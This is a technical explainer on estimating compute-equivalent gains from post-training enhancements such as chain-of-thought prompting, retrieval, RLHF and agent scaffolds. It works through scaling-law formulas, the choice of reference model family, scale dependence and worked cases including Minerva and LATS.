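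| 13B | 1.56 × 10^23 | 8.5 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 16x | 21x |
| 70B | 8.4 × 10^23 | 17.0 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 71x | 115x |

The first row is the most trustworthy. With chain of thought, the 7B model should score 16.7%, almost the same as the plain 70B model, which used ten times the compute. The gain of 9.5x therefore lies within the range of real Llama-2 models. For the 70B model, the same calculation requires a plain Llama-2 trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, far beyond the Llama-2 equivalent of any model in the data. At that distance, a small error in the plain curve can change the gain a lot. If the curve's slope were 20% steeper, starting from the same score at 7B, the plain 70B model would score 20% instead of 17%, and its gain would fall from 71x to 24x. The 71x figure is therefore an extrapolation, though the curves do support the claim that chain of thought helps larger models more on this test.

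Self-consistency adds much less than chain of thought. Over a chain-of-thought baseline, voting over five sampled answers gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1x at 7B and 1.3x at 70B. Ruan and colleagues report that chain of thought has a much more pronounced scaling trend than voting.

They fitted a second pair of curves for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The formula gives chain of thought a gain of 2.6x at 7B and 5.1x at 70B on these tasks, well below the gains on GSM8K.

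There is a complication for models outside the reference family. The plain and chain-of-thought fits weight the capabilities differently, with the weight on MMLU rising from 1.5 to 5.0. A model can therefore have one equivalent compute on the plain curve and another on the enhanced one. Phi-2 corresponds to 6 × 10^23 Llama-2 FLOP without chain of thought and 1.3 × 10^24 with it. Reading the gap between the curves at the first figure gives a gain of 53x, but putting Phi-2's own benchmark scores into both fits gives over 200x. Both numbers are extrapolations. For any particular model outside the reference family, the second procedure is the right one:

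log₁₀CEG = (P₁ − P₀)/w₀,

where P₀ and P₁ are that model's values from the plain and enhanced fits.

### How well the predictions have held up

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves on the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B and tested them on the other 30. On GSM8K, the capability measures predicted the stronger models' scores accurately under all three conditions, and better than training compute or model size did. On BIG-Bench Hard, training compute alone also predicted scores reasonably well, except for Phi's.

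They published the fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-72B. The forecasts for chain of thought and self-consistency were reasonable. They described the plain-prompting forecasts as "a bit off", though these were still more accurate than forecasts from compute. This is a good result for predicting scores but less reassuring for CEG, because the analyst has to invert the plain-prompting curve to calculate it.

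Capability measures also predicted performance better than compute in later tests by other groups. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) fitted curves to older models and used them to predict newer ones, with 38 models and six benchmarks in total. Predictions from the first principal component of the other benchmarks had a root-mean-square error of 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 for ratings from human votes. The error for training compute was 10.2 points, even after correcting for overtraining.

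Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a much larger sample of 4,395 models and predicted each of 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks from the rest. The average squared error was 1.47 for Ruan and colleagues' components and 3.56 for model size alone. Kearns's own method, which allows for measurement error in the benchmarks, reached 1.16. The difference from 1.47 was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one subtask. Kearns also objects that the first component, which always explained at least 73% of the variance, is partly a stand-in for model size. This is a serious fault in a measure of distinct abilities, but it matters less for CEG, whose axis is meant to represent scale.

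### Choosing a small set of models

Running a new technique on 47 models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would do nearly as well. They tried every combination of whole families within a limit on the number of models and kept the one that minimised

Tr[SᵀS·(S_MᵀS_M)^(−1)],

where S is the table of capabilities for all candidates, with one row per model, and S_M is the same table for the chosen ones. The expression is proportional to the total expected prediction error over all candidates. It is small when the chosen models differ widely in every capability, because the data then pin down the weights β well. It needs no scores on the target task, so the analyst can choose the models before testing the enhancement.

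Twelve models chosen this way from the 47 reproduced the trends for plain prompting, chain of thought and self-consistency. Random sets did much worse, even with 16 or 20 models. For a set of twelve, Ruan and colleagues recommend three sizes of Llama-2, two of Llama-3, three of DeepSeek-Coder and four of Falcon, which cover weak, strong and code-trained models. The list dates from 2024, but anyone can apply the criterion to newer models. Zhang and colleagues used a related criterion that accounts for the size of the models as well as their number. They recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and with 5% on two of their six benchmarks.

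The chosen models also need scores on every benchmark that defines the capabilities. Leaderboards used to supply these, but *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) had to estimate the missing 76.7% of its table of model scores before applying Ruan and colleagues' method. With a dozen models, it is safer to rerun all the benchmarks.

### The choice of reference family

A gain in equivalent FLOPs belongs to the reference family. If an enhancement raises the plain-curve value from P to P*, the gain is 10^((P* − P)/w_f), so changing from family f to family g gives

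CEG_g = CEG_f^(w_f/w_g).

Enhancements look more valuable when measured in a family that improves slowly with compute, because its slope is small. The published weights and benchmark scores are enough to estimate the slopes of other families. The improvement from 6.5% to 16.7% is worth 9.5x the pretraining compute in Llama-2, about 10x in Qwen1.5, 17x in the first Llama family and more than 60x in Phi, although the Phi slope rests on only two models. Ruan and colleagues show that Phi and DeepSeek-Coder begin to benefit from chain of thought at lower compute than other families, but then improve more slowly.

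Llama-2 is a convenient but not ideal reference. Its line has only three points. All three models were trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is 286 per parameter for the smallest and 29 for the largest. The smallest is therefore much further from compute-optimal training than the largest, and the correction formula for badly proportioned models implies that 9.5x is too low. Qwen1.5 would make a more reliable reference because it has seven sizes in the same data and almost the same slope.

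Two successors to the method reduce the dependence on individual families by making them share more of the curve. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, analysed 30 families and 12 benchmarks with the formula

skill = α_f + β₁·log N + β₂·log D + β₃·log N·log D,

with N and D again standing for parameters and training tokens. There is one such formula for each of a few skills. Each family has its own starting level α_f, but all families share the β coefficients, so one model is enough to place a new family. In predicting larger models from the smallest member of a family, Sloth often had lower errors than methods based on compute alone. Size and data enter separately, as in Krajewski and colleagues' formula, so the analyst can again derive a compute-optimal baseline, here one for each skill.

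If all families shared these coefficients and divided their compute between size and data in the same way, the gain would not depend on which family served as the reference. Sloth assumes that the coefficients are shared, but the slope for Phi is evidence against this. Polo and colleagues criticise Ruan and colleagues for giving each family its own slope, which is hard to estimate from a few models. This criticism applies mainly to forecasting a family's next model. A CEG needs only the reference family's slope, so the remedy is to choose a reference family with many sizes.

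In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) keep the shared coefficients but treat each family's starting level as a random draw from a common distribution. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the number of families grows, if the statistical model is correct, and they derive prediction intervals for language models nobody has evaluated. An analyst could use these intervals to calculate an interval for the gain. That interval would account for uncertainty within the assumed formula, but not for the possibility that families have different slopes.

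### Contamination and post-training

The method assumes that benchmark scores reflect capability. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that leaked test questions would break this assumption, as would differences in efficiency between models in the same family. Legitimate practice on the kinds of tasks the benchmarks test can also distort the results. If it raised a model's MMLU score by 7 points, the lead that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced to such practice, and changed nothing else, the model's predicted gain on GSM8K would rise by a factor of about 1.7. This happens because the chain-of-thought fit puts much more weight on MMLU than the plain fit does. Fine-tuning all the models equally before running the benchmarks would reduce this error.

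Post-training raises a different problem because it can change a model in ways that extra pretraining does not. Polo and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning greatly improved instruction following but had mixed effects on reasoning and knowledge. If the target task depends heavily on following instructions, a tuned model may look equivalent to a much larger base model even though the two differ in other respects.

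Ruan and colleagues avoided this in the GSM8K experiment by using only base models. When they analysed instruction-tuned models separately, three components explained 98.6% of the variance, so the low-dimensional pattern still held after the kind of post-training used in 2023. They left it to later work to study fine-tuning as an enhancement and more intensive use of inference compute. Reasoning models combine the two, so a good fit for chain-of-thought prompts is weak evidence that the method will work for these models.

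Pimpale and colleagues point out that a component built from saturated benchmarks can no longer distinguish between strong models, because they all score near the ceiling. The same problem affects other scales that pool benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, unless harder tests replace the old ones. Ruan and colleagues obtained reasonable forecasts on harder tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only after including stronger models in the fit.

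*Prescriptive Scaling* fitted pooled sigmoid curves to the 98th percentile of post-trained scores and found that they held up on models released in the following months. The share of new models below the curve differed from the intended 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute. A more flexible curve did no better than the sigmoid.

The curve for mathematics has moved furthest. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated upper limit on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Not all of this improvement comes from post-training, because newer models of a given size were also trained on more and better data. To avoid crediting a new technique with gains from other sources, the plain and enhanced scores should come from the same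 models, and the pool should include models about as recent as the one under study.

These curves could also serve as a baseline. The calculation would then give the extra pretraining needed to match an enhancement when developers already apply the best ordinary post-training. This figure is useful to forecasters, but it is smaller than the gain over a plain model wherever post-training already helps, so the two should not appear in the same column.

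A newer approach gets more information out of a single family. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tests models on the same problems with parts of a reference solution added to the prompt, so that weak models give informative scores on problems they could not solve alone. These scores help locate the curve for unaided performance, and in 17 of 19 comparisons the method's average forecast for the largest model beat the baseline forecast. The method requires only reference solutions and a change of prompt, and it avoids having to choose a reference family. However, it was tested on forecasts of accuracy, and calculating a CEG would still require inverting the fitted curve.

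## Checking how the gain changes with the task and the size of the model

The methods described so far measure the gain at one model size on one test. Forecasters and regulators usually want to apply the result to larger models or to a wider range of work. That is safe only if the gain stays about the same, and it often changes.

### Why the gain depends on scale

Suppose that scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, both with and without the enhancement. The plain curve is P = a + b·log₁₀C and the enhanced curve is P* = a' + b'·log₁₀C. A plain model with compute C' matches the enhanced one when a + b·log₁₀C' = a' + b'·log₁₀C. Solving for log₁₀C' and subtracting log₁₀C gives

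log₁₀CEG = [(a' − a) + (b' − b)·log₁₀C]/b.

The numerator is the number of points that the enhancement adds at compute C. Dividing by b, the slope of the baseline curve, converts those points into orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. The gain is the same at every C only if the enhanced curve's slope, b', equals b. If the enhanced curve is steeper, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^((b' − b)/b). If it is flatter, the gain shrinks as compute increases and eventually falls below 1.

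In a hypothetical example, plain models score 20% at 10^22 FLOP and improve by 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, while enhanced models score 25% at 10^22 FLOP and improve by 15 points per tenfold increase.

| Compute C (FLOP) | Plain score, % | Enhanced score, % | Extra compute a plain model needs to catch up | Compute an enhanced model saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 20 | 25 | 3.2x | 2.2x |
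| 10^23 | 30 | 40 | 10x | 4.6x |
| 10^24 | 40 | 55 | 32x | 10x |

The technique is the same in every row, but its gain is ten times as large in the last row as in the first. Below 10^21 FLOP, where the two lines cross, the technique would make performance worse.

### Catching up and saving compute

The last column of the table uses the other definition of the gain, which divides a plain model's compute C by the smaller compute with which an enhanced model gets the same score:

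log₁₀(compute saved) = [(a' − a) + (b' − b)·log₁₀C]/b'.

The numerator is the same as before, but the divisor is now the slope of the enhanced curve. Davidson and colleagues consider the two definitions equally valid. Both give the same ratio for any pair of models with equal scores. In the example, an enhanced model with 10^23 FLOP scores the same as a plain one with 10^24, so the ratio is 10x under either definition. But that 10x is the gain at 10^23 FLOP under the first definition and at 10^24 under the second.

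Which definition to use depends on which model's compute is already fixed. A safety evaluator may have a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and want to know how capable it could become after release. Under the first definition, the enhancement would make it perform like a plain model trained with 32 times as much compute. A regulator with a threshold at 10^24 FLOP may want to know how little compute somebody needs to match a plain model at the threshold. The regulator should use the second definition, which gives a tenth of the threshold, or 10^23 FLOP. A regulator who used 32x by mistake would expect 3 × 10^22 FLOP to be enough, but an enhanced model trained with that much compute scores only 32.5%.

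Real curves bend, so the slopes change along the way. In general, the logarithm of the gain grows with log₁₀C at the rate

(slope of the enhanced curve at C)/(slope of the plain curve at C') − 1.

The relevant slope of the plain curve is the one at the matching score. If two S-shaped curves are one order of magnitude of compute apart, the gain is 10 throughout, even though the difference in points is large in the middle and small at both ends. A shrinking difference in points is therefore weak evidence that the gain is shrinking.

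To check for a trend, an analyst needs scores with and without the enhancement at three or more model sizes. The analyst should extrapolate cautiously, because in the example a one-point error in b' makes the gain wrong by a factor of 1.6 only two orders of magnitude beyond the data.

### Evidence from pretraining

The most careful measurements of this effect concern pretraining algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The researchers trained both at sizes up to 29 million parameters and, for each, fitted a power law relating the avoidable part of the error in predicting text to compute. The exponent was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs.

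A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so the formulas above apply with the exponents as slopes. The compute saved grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The extra compute an LSTM needs to match the Transformer grows faster, by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. The published gains use the first measure. They are 7.9x at one level of error, 29x at a lower one and, by extrapolation, about 77x at 2017 budgets.

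Other innovations had nearly the same effect at every size. Four later changes to the Transformer, including a new activation function and a new way to encode word positions, together gave a gain of only 1.33x, and the exponent without them was 0.089. The researchers treat this gain as a fixed factor. If the small difference in exponents is real, the gain would still grow by about 10% per tenfold increase in compute, or 1.8x over six orders of magnitude. They calculate that the gain from switching to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data first shrinks with compute and then grows, a pattern that tests at only two sizes could miss.

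The extrapolations run from around 10^16 FLOP to more than 10^22, and the results are very sensitive to the exponents. The central estimate for all the innovations between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360x. Changing the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by a quarter in either direction, while keeping the fit at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total to 485x or about 36,000x.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter, describes earlier experiments by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. On a model with 165 million parameters, three techniques that the team classed as useful at any scale together gave a gain of about 3.5x. For the Transformer itself, Josephson gives a gain of 10x to 50x at large scale. These results are weaker evidence about how gains change with scale, because the team tested only one model size and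 relied on earlier literature for much of the classification. One of the three techniques, FlashAttention, speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5x may partly measure savings in time rather than in FLOP.

A gain that grows with scale can also look like progress over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design. Their efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2x relative to ordinary Transformers. The same could happen with post-training enhancements. If developers applied the hypothetical technique above, unchanged, to models with ten times more compute each year, its measured gain would rise 3.2-fold a year. Davidson and colleagues measured each enhancement at whatever scale its inventors had used, so a trend fitted to those gains, like the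 one by Lifland and colleagues, may partly reflect the models getting larger.

### What carries over to post-training

The algebra also applies to post-training enhancements, as does the advice to test at several model sizes, since a technique that looks useless on a small model may help a large one. The exponents and multipliers do not carry over, because neither group studied fine-tuning, prompting or scaffolds, and both measured the error in predicting text. That error can keep falling smoothly over many orders of magnitude, but a benchmark score has a ceiling, so an enhanced curve that starts out steeper must eventually flatten.

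The gain from some post-training techniques also depends on model size for reasons these experiments don't cover. Orca learned from the explanations of larger models, and Davidson and colleagues point out that this method needs a teacher better than the student. Its gain should therefore fall towards 1 as the student approaches the teacher's level. Toolformer shows the opposite pattern, because its smallest versions struggled to learn to use tools.

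The trend can differ between tasks even for one technique. Ruan and colleagues' fitted curves imply that the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on GSM8K rises steeply with the size of Llama-2. On the Anthropic models, Davidson and colleagues saw no noticeable increase in the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting between 52 and 175 billion parameters, except on the algebra test AQuA.

### Retrieval on four datasets

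*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) introduced RETRO, a language model that looks up passages similar to its input in a database of 1.75 trillion tokens and uses them to predict what comes next. Borgeaud and colleagues also added retrieval to already pretrained models by freezing their weights and training only the new parts, on 3% as many text sequences as in pretraining. Davidson and colleagues used this second version because only it counts as a post-training enhancement.

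On C4, a collection of web pages, retrieval gave a gain of more than 8x for the smallest model and more than 17x for the next size up. On Wikitext103, which consists of Wikipedia articles, the smallest model with retrieval beat the largest without it, a gain of more than 43x. There was almost no gain on Curation Corpus, where the model must summarise an article, or on LAMBADA, where it must supply the last word of a passage.

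Borgeaud and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to the contents of the database. A summary in Curation Corpus includes only information from the article, which the model has already been given, whereas Wikitext103 resembles many pages in the database. In a separate test on Wikitext103, a plain model had a perplexity of 23.0. Retrieval from Wikipedia alone reduced this to 19.0, and retrieval from the full database reduced it to 3.9. The researchers attribute part of the last drop to copied text that their filters had missed. Retrieval still helped on C4, Curation Corpus and Wikitext103 with passages that shared fewer than eight consecutive tokens with the closest text in the database, so copying does not explain all of the benefit. But a gain of 43x depends on the database as well as the method.

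The 43x figure is also approximate. It is the ratio of 7.5 billion parameters to 172 million, and both counts include the parts added for retrieval. The plain models have 6.98 billion and 132 million parameters, a ratio of 53x. These counts leave out the output layer, which nearly doubles the smallest model's computation because the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. Including it lowers the ratio to about 30x.

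Borgeaud and colleagues found that their RETRO models, which were trained with retrieval from the start, kept a constant advantage from 150 million to 7 billion parameters, equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in model size. Fang and colleagues also found no reliable trend with size in the gains from retrieval on a knowledge test. The smallest RETRO model improved with up to 10 retrieved passages and the largest with up to 40, so using the same number at every size could create a trend or hide one.

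### Solved examples in the prompt

Davidson and colleagues' estimates for few-shot prompting of GPT-3 range from about 2x to more than 26x. The low figures come from PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and CoQA, in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. On both, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with several examples beat the 13-billion-parameter model with fewer. The larger model had no examples on CoQA but one on PhysicalQA, so the PhysicalQA figure measures only the gain from examples beyond the first.

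On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter model with one example beat the 175-billion-parameter model with none. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* suggests that examples can have such large effects because, without one, even a person may find it hard to tell what form the answer should take. An example shows the form directly, while extra pretraining may help little. There was less to gain on CoQA, where the largest model scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them.

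The benefit of examples often grew with model size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores, so b' was larger than b and the gain increased with scale. OpenAI's researchers warn against treating that average as a meaningful benchmark, and the average reveals little about how fast the gain grows on any one task.

### Human preferences as the target

InstructGPT has the widest spread in gain. To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers. The labellers then ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model rated highly. Their main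 test was how often labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of other models.

This measure produced the gain of more than 3,900x. The three tests with a gain of more than 130x were TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat common misconceptions, and two summarisation tests. But reinforcement learning lowered scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP and on translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reversed much, but not all, of the decline.

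Labeller preference produced the largest figure partly because the training optimised it, which raised the number of points gained, the numerator of the formula. The denominator is also small. Pretraining optimises the prediction of text, and a bigger model is not automatically better at doing what a user asks, so matching the improvement through pretraining alone would take an enormous amount of compute. Overfitting to particular labellers or prompts does not seem to explain the improvement. Labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often, and the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training set.

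Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 3,900x by multiplying 30x from the labellers' demonstrations by 130x from reinforcement learning. No pair of models in the study shows a gain that large, since the largest is only about 130 times the size of the smallest. The 30x matches the ratio between the 175- and 6-billion-parameter models, so it applies to the 6-billion-parameter model. The product is valid only if the demonstrations would give the same gain at 175 billion parameters, which can't be checked because there is no larger plain model to compare against.

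The TruthfulQA result has a different weakness. These are the percentages of true answers that Ouyang and colleagues report with two prompts:

| Prompt | Plain 1.3B | Plain 6B | Plain 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six example questions and answers | 31.2 | 22.0 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Instruction to answer carefully | 34.0 | 41.4 | 57.0 | 35.5 |

With the first prompt, the small InstructGPT narrowly beats the largest plain model, which implies a gain of more than 130x, but the plain model the same size as InstructGPT beats both. With the second prompt, plain models score higher as they get larger, and InstructGPT scores between the two smaller ones, so the gain is below 5x. The training did raise the share of answers that are both true and informative, a stricter measure, from 19.3% to 28.5% with the first prompt. A version trained without the added pretraining text answered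 truthfully 55% of the time with the first prompt and 63% with the second. The method can therefore improve truthfulness considerably, but the 130x figure is a poor measure of that improvement.

### Summarising several tasks

Gains are ratios, so the natural average is the geometric mean. With a weight w_i for each task and weights that add up to 1,

log₁₀G = Σ w_i·log₁₀CEG_i.

The smallest RETRO model had gains of about 1, 1, 8 and 43 on the four datasets. The arithmetic mean is 13, mostly because of the 43 on Wikitext103, while the geometric mean is 4.3. Since 8 and 43 are lower bounds, the average gain is better summarized as "more than about 4x". Both means exclude the 17x gain on C4 because it comes from a larger model.

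The mean must include tasks with no gain, each with a value of 1. Leaving out the two in this example would raise it from 4.3x to 18.5x. If the enhancement hurts performance on a task, the gain is below 1, and 0.5 on one task cancels 2 on another. The gain is undefined where scores without the enhancement stay flat or fall as compute increases. The analyst should leave such tasks out of the mean but list them, with the enhancement's effect on the score in points.

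Weighting all tasks equally seldom matches how people use a model. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of customer requests, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, which benchmarks usually test, made up about 18%. Suppose a technique has a gain of 10x on classification and question answering and none on other requests. Weighting by those shares gives an overall gain of 10^0.18, or about 1.5x. The shares come from early users of OpenAI's test interface, so other applications need their own weights.

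A very flat baseline can dominate even a geometric mean. Suppose that an enhancement adds 10 points on each of two tests, and that a tenfold increase in pretraining adds 20 points on the first but only 2 on the second. The gains are 3.2x and 100,000x, with a geometric mean of about 560x. The alternative is to average the scores first and then calculate one gain:

log₁₀G = Σ w_i·Δ_i / Σ w_i·b_i,

where Δ_i is the number of points added on task i and b_i the plain slope. This gives 8x, a far more believable summary. It amounts to weighting each task's log gain by how much pretraining helps on that task. The cost is that it treats a point on one test as equal to a point on another, which is the assumption that CEG was meant to avoid. When the two methods disagree this much, the analyst should report both and name the task responsible.

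No average of these gains measures general ability, because an enhancement matches a G-fold increase in pretraining across a set of tasks only if its gain is at least G on every one of them. The relevant figure is the smallest gain in the set, which for RETRO is about 1x. For example, labellers preferred the finished 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fine-tuning the small model on the labellers' demonstrations left it at 52.8%, while plain GPT-3 scores 54.9% at 1.3 billion parameters and 78.1% at 175 billion.

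The full range is therefore worth reporting next to any average, as Davidson and colleagues do for Toolformer, whose gain ranges from none to more than 20x. Someone forecasting broad progress should focus mainly on the average and the lower end. Someone assessing one dangerous skill needs the gain on tests of that skill, since a technique that doesn't help with most tasks may still improve that skill a great deal.

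## What to report when no pretrained model matches the enhanced system

Calculating a compute-equivalent gain requires a plain model, real or interpolated, that scores as well as the enhanced one. For the strongest enhancements there often isn't one. This can happen in four ways:

- The enhanced score is above every plain score, but plain scores are still rising with compute. A gain exists, but the analyst has to extrapolate to find it.
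- Plain scores barely change with compute, so almost any improvement implies an enormous multiplier.
- The enhanced score is near the highest that the benchmark allows, so small errors in the score change the gain a lot.
- A plain model can't attempt the task at all, for instance because it involves running code or browsing the web. The equation P(C') = P*(C) then has no solution.

### Minerva on two mathematics tests

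The 2023 survey's largest figures from a fitted curve are for Minerva, a fine-tuned PaLM introduced in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022). Davidson and colleagues' straight-line results were 5x on GSM8K, 1,700x on MATH and 1,200,000x on MATH with majority voting, though they doubted some of them.

The table shows why, using scores refitted with a straight line, Krajewski and colleagues' power law, and a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100%. As in the survey, each gain is the compute at which the fitted curve matches the enhanced model's score, divided by the model's actual pretraining compute. The last column is the bound from comparing the enhanced model with plain PaLM 540B.

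| Enhanced model and test | Plain 540B score, % | Enhanced score, % | Straight line | Power law | Sigmoid | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 62B, GSM8K | 56.5 | 52.4 | 5.7x | 5.4x | 5.2x | below 9x |
| Minerva 62B with voting, GSM8K | 56.5 | 68.5 | 20x | 19x | 12x | above 9x |
| Minerva 8B, MATH | 8.8 | 14.1 | 1,400x | 300x | 180x | above 63x |
| Minerva 8B with voting, MATH | 8.8 | 25.4 | 830,000x | 4,400x | 910x | above 63x |

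The straight-line results are close to the published ones. In the first row, the enhanced score lies between two plain scores, and the choice of curve hardly affects the estimate. In the second, the enhanced score is a little above the plain scores, and the estimates still agree to within a factor of two. On MATH the estimates differ by a factor of eight, or by a factor of 900 with voting. All three curves pass within 0.6 points of every plain MATH score, so we can't tell from the PaLM data which is right.

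The straight line assumes that scores keep rising at the rate seen so far, which on MATH is about 4 points per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, each extra point multiplies the gain by 1.8, so the 11 points from voting multiply it by about 600. But the true curve may steepen, as it did on GSM8K, where plain PaLM went from 4.1% at 8 billion parameters to 33.0% at 62 billion. A plain model would then need far less compute than the line predicts to reach 25.4%.

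The straight-line fit is also suspect because its estimate changes so much with model size. For Minerva 62B without voting, which scored 27.6% on MATH, it gives a gain of 400,000x, nearly 300 times its estimate for the 8B model. The sigmoid gives 160x, close to its 180x for the 8B model, but it could be wrong too, since it extrapolates well beyond the data. The bound of more than 63x for Minerva 8B is much safer, because that model clearly outscored a real model with 63 times as much compute.

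### Baselines that are nearly flat

Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested the models on OCWCourses, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems. Plain PaLM scored 1.5% at 8 billion parameters, 5.9% at 62 billion and 7.1% at 540 billion. The largest model used nearly nine times the compute of the middle one and scored 1.2 points higher, a difference of about three problems.

Minerva 62B scored 12.9% on the same test. A straight line through all three plain scores gives it a gain of about 430x, while a line through the upper two gives about 290,000x. The upper two scores differ by three problems, which could be due to chance. The true slope at the upper end might therefore be zero, in which case the data set no upper limit on the gain. The negative slope on AQuA was a more extreme case of this.

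A bound from a pair of models is still valid on a flat baseline, provided the enhanced model clearly outscores the plain one. But the bound mostly reflects how large a plain model someone has trained. It is more informative to report that further training on mathematics added 7.0 points to the 62B model's score, while nearly nine times more pretraining added 1.2.

### LATS on a programming test

The LATS agent searches through possible actions, scores them, and reflects on failed attempts. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, tested it on HumanEval, where the model writes short Python programs. GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8% of the problems, and GPT-4 without it solved 80.1%. OpenAI had not disclosed either model's training compute, so Davidson and colleagues used outside estimates of about 2 × 10^24 FLOP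 for GPT-3.5 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. These estimates put the gain above about 10x.

The two scores differ by only six problems out of 164, which could easily be chance, and a later test reversed the order. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, ran the comparison again with two generations of the models:

| Model versions | Plain GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with LATS | Plain GPT-4 |
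|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 75.2% | 77.4% | 86.5% |
| Early 2024 | 73.9% | 80.4% | 89.6% |

GPT-4 scored higher both times, so the gain was below 10x if the estimates of compute are right. Interpolating between the two plain models gives 1.6x for the older versions and 2.6x for the newer ones. The score with LATS was only slightly lower than in the original paper, but the plain scores were much higher. Zhou and colleagues' chain-of-thought baseline for GPT-3.5 had solved 46.9% of the problems. The survey's bound therefore depended heavily on a low plain score for GPT-4.

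Gains are also hard to measure on HumanEval when scores are near the ceiling. Kapoor and colleagues got 92.0% from GPT-4 simply by having it try again, up to five times, when its program failed the example tests, and 93.2% by also making its output more random on the later attempts. Few problems were left on which a better scaffold could show an advantage, so the lack of a further gain is weak evidence that the scaffold is useless. Estimates of large gains are just as unreliable near the ceiling. If plain scores follow a sigmoid with a steepness of k = 2 and a ceiling of 95%, because some problems are faulty, raising the enhanced score from 93% to 94% multiplies the estimated gain by 2.2. With a ceiling of 100%, the same increase multiplies it by only 1.2.

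### LATS on question answering

The survey's estimate for LATS on HotpotQA, 10^(39/15) or about 400x, is even less certain. The 39 points are GPT-3.5's gain from using LATS (71%) instead of ReAct (32%), a simpler scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and actions such as searches. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the 15 points, which are roughly GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 when both answered directly.

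The 15 points are in the exponent's denominator, so small changes matter. If the gap were 12 points, the gain would be 1,800x, and if it were 18 points, 150x. Chen and colleagues used 500 questions, so an error of three points would not be surprising. They also measured the gap with two other ways of prompting the models:

| How the models answered | GPT-3.5, % | GPT-4, % | Gap, points | Gain for LATS |
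|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 22.4 | 37.2 | 14.8 | 430x |
| With chain of thought | 28.0 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 200x |
| With ReAct | 31.4 | 42.0 | 10.6 | 4,800x |

The 39-point gain is measured against ReAct, so the ReAct row is the consistent choice, but it gives the least believable figure. The result also depends on the assumed compute ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. With the 15-point gap, a ratio of 5 would give 66x, and a ratio of 20 would give 2,400x.

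The 39 points also come from an uneven comparison. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the environment told the agent whether each answer was right, and LATS could make up to 50 attempts at a question, whereas a plain model answers once without feedback. Taking the best of repeated ReAct attempts raised the score from 32% to 38%, and using 38% as the baseline lowers the estimate from 400x to 160x. All the scores with scaffolds come from just 100 questions. LATS clearly helped on this test, but the data don't determine even the order of magnitude of its gain.

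### Tasks that plain models cannot attempt

Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for several scaffolds, in two cases because they lacked data. Tree of Thoughts has a model propose and evaluate partial solutions. Its inventors tested it on three new tasks, including a number puzzle called the Game of 24, and compared it with other prompting methods. Estimating a gain would require scores without the scaffold at several levels of training compute. Parsel splits a programming problem into functions and tests combinations of them. It solved 25.5% of the problems in a benchmark called APPS, but the programming models Codex and AlphaCode had each solved at most 14.5%, so no score without the scaffold matched Parsel's. Further experiments could in principle supply the missing data for both.

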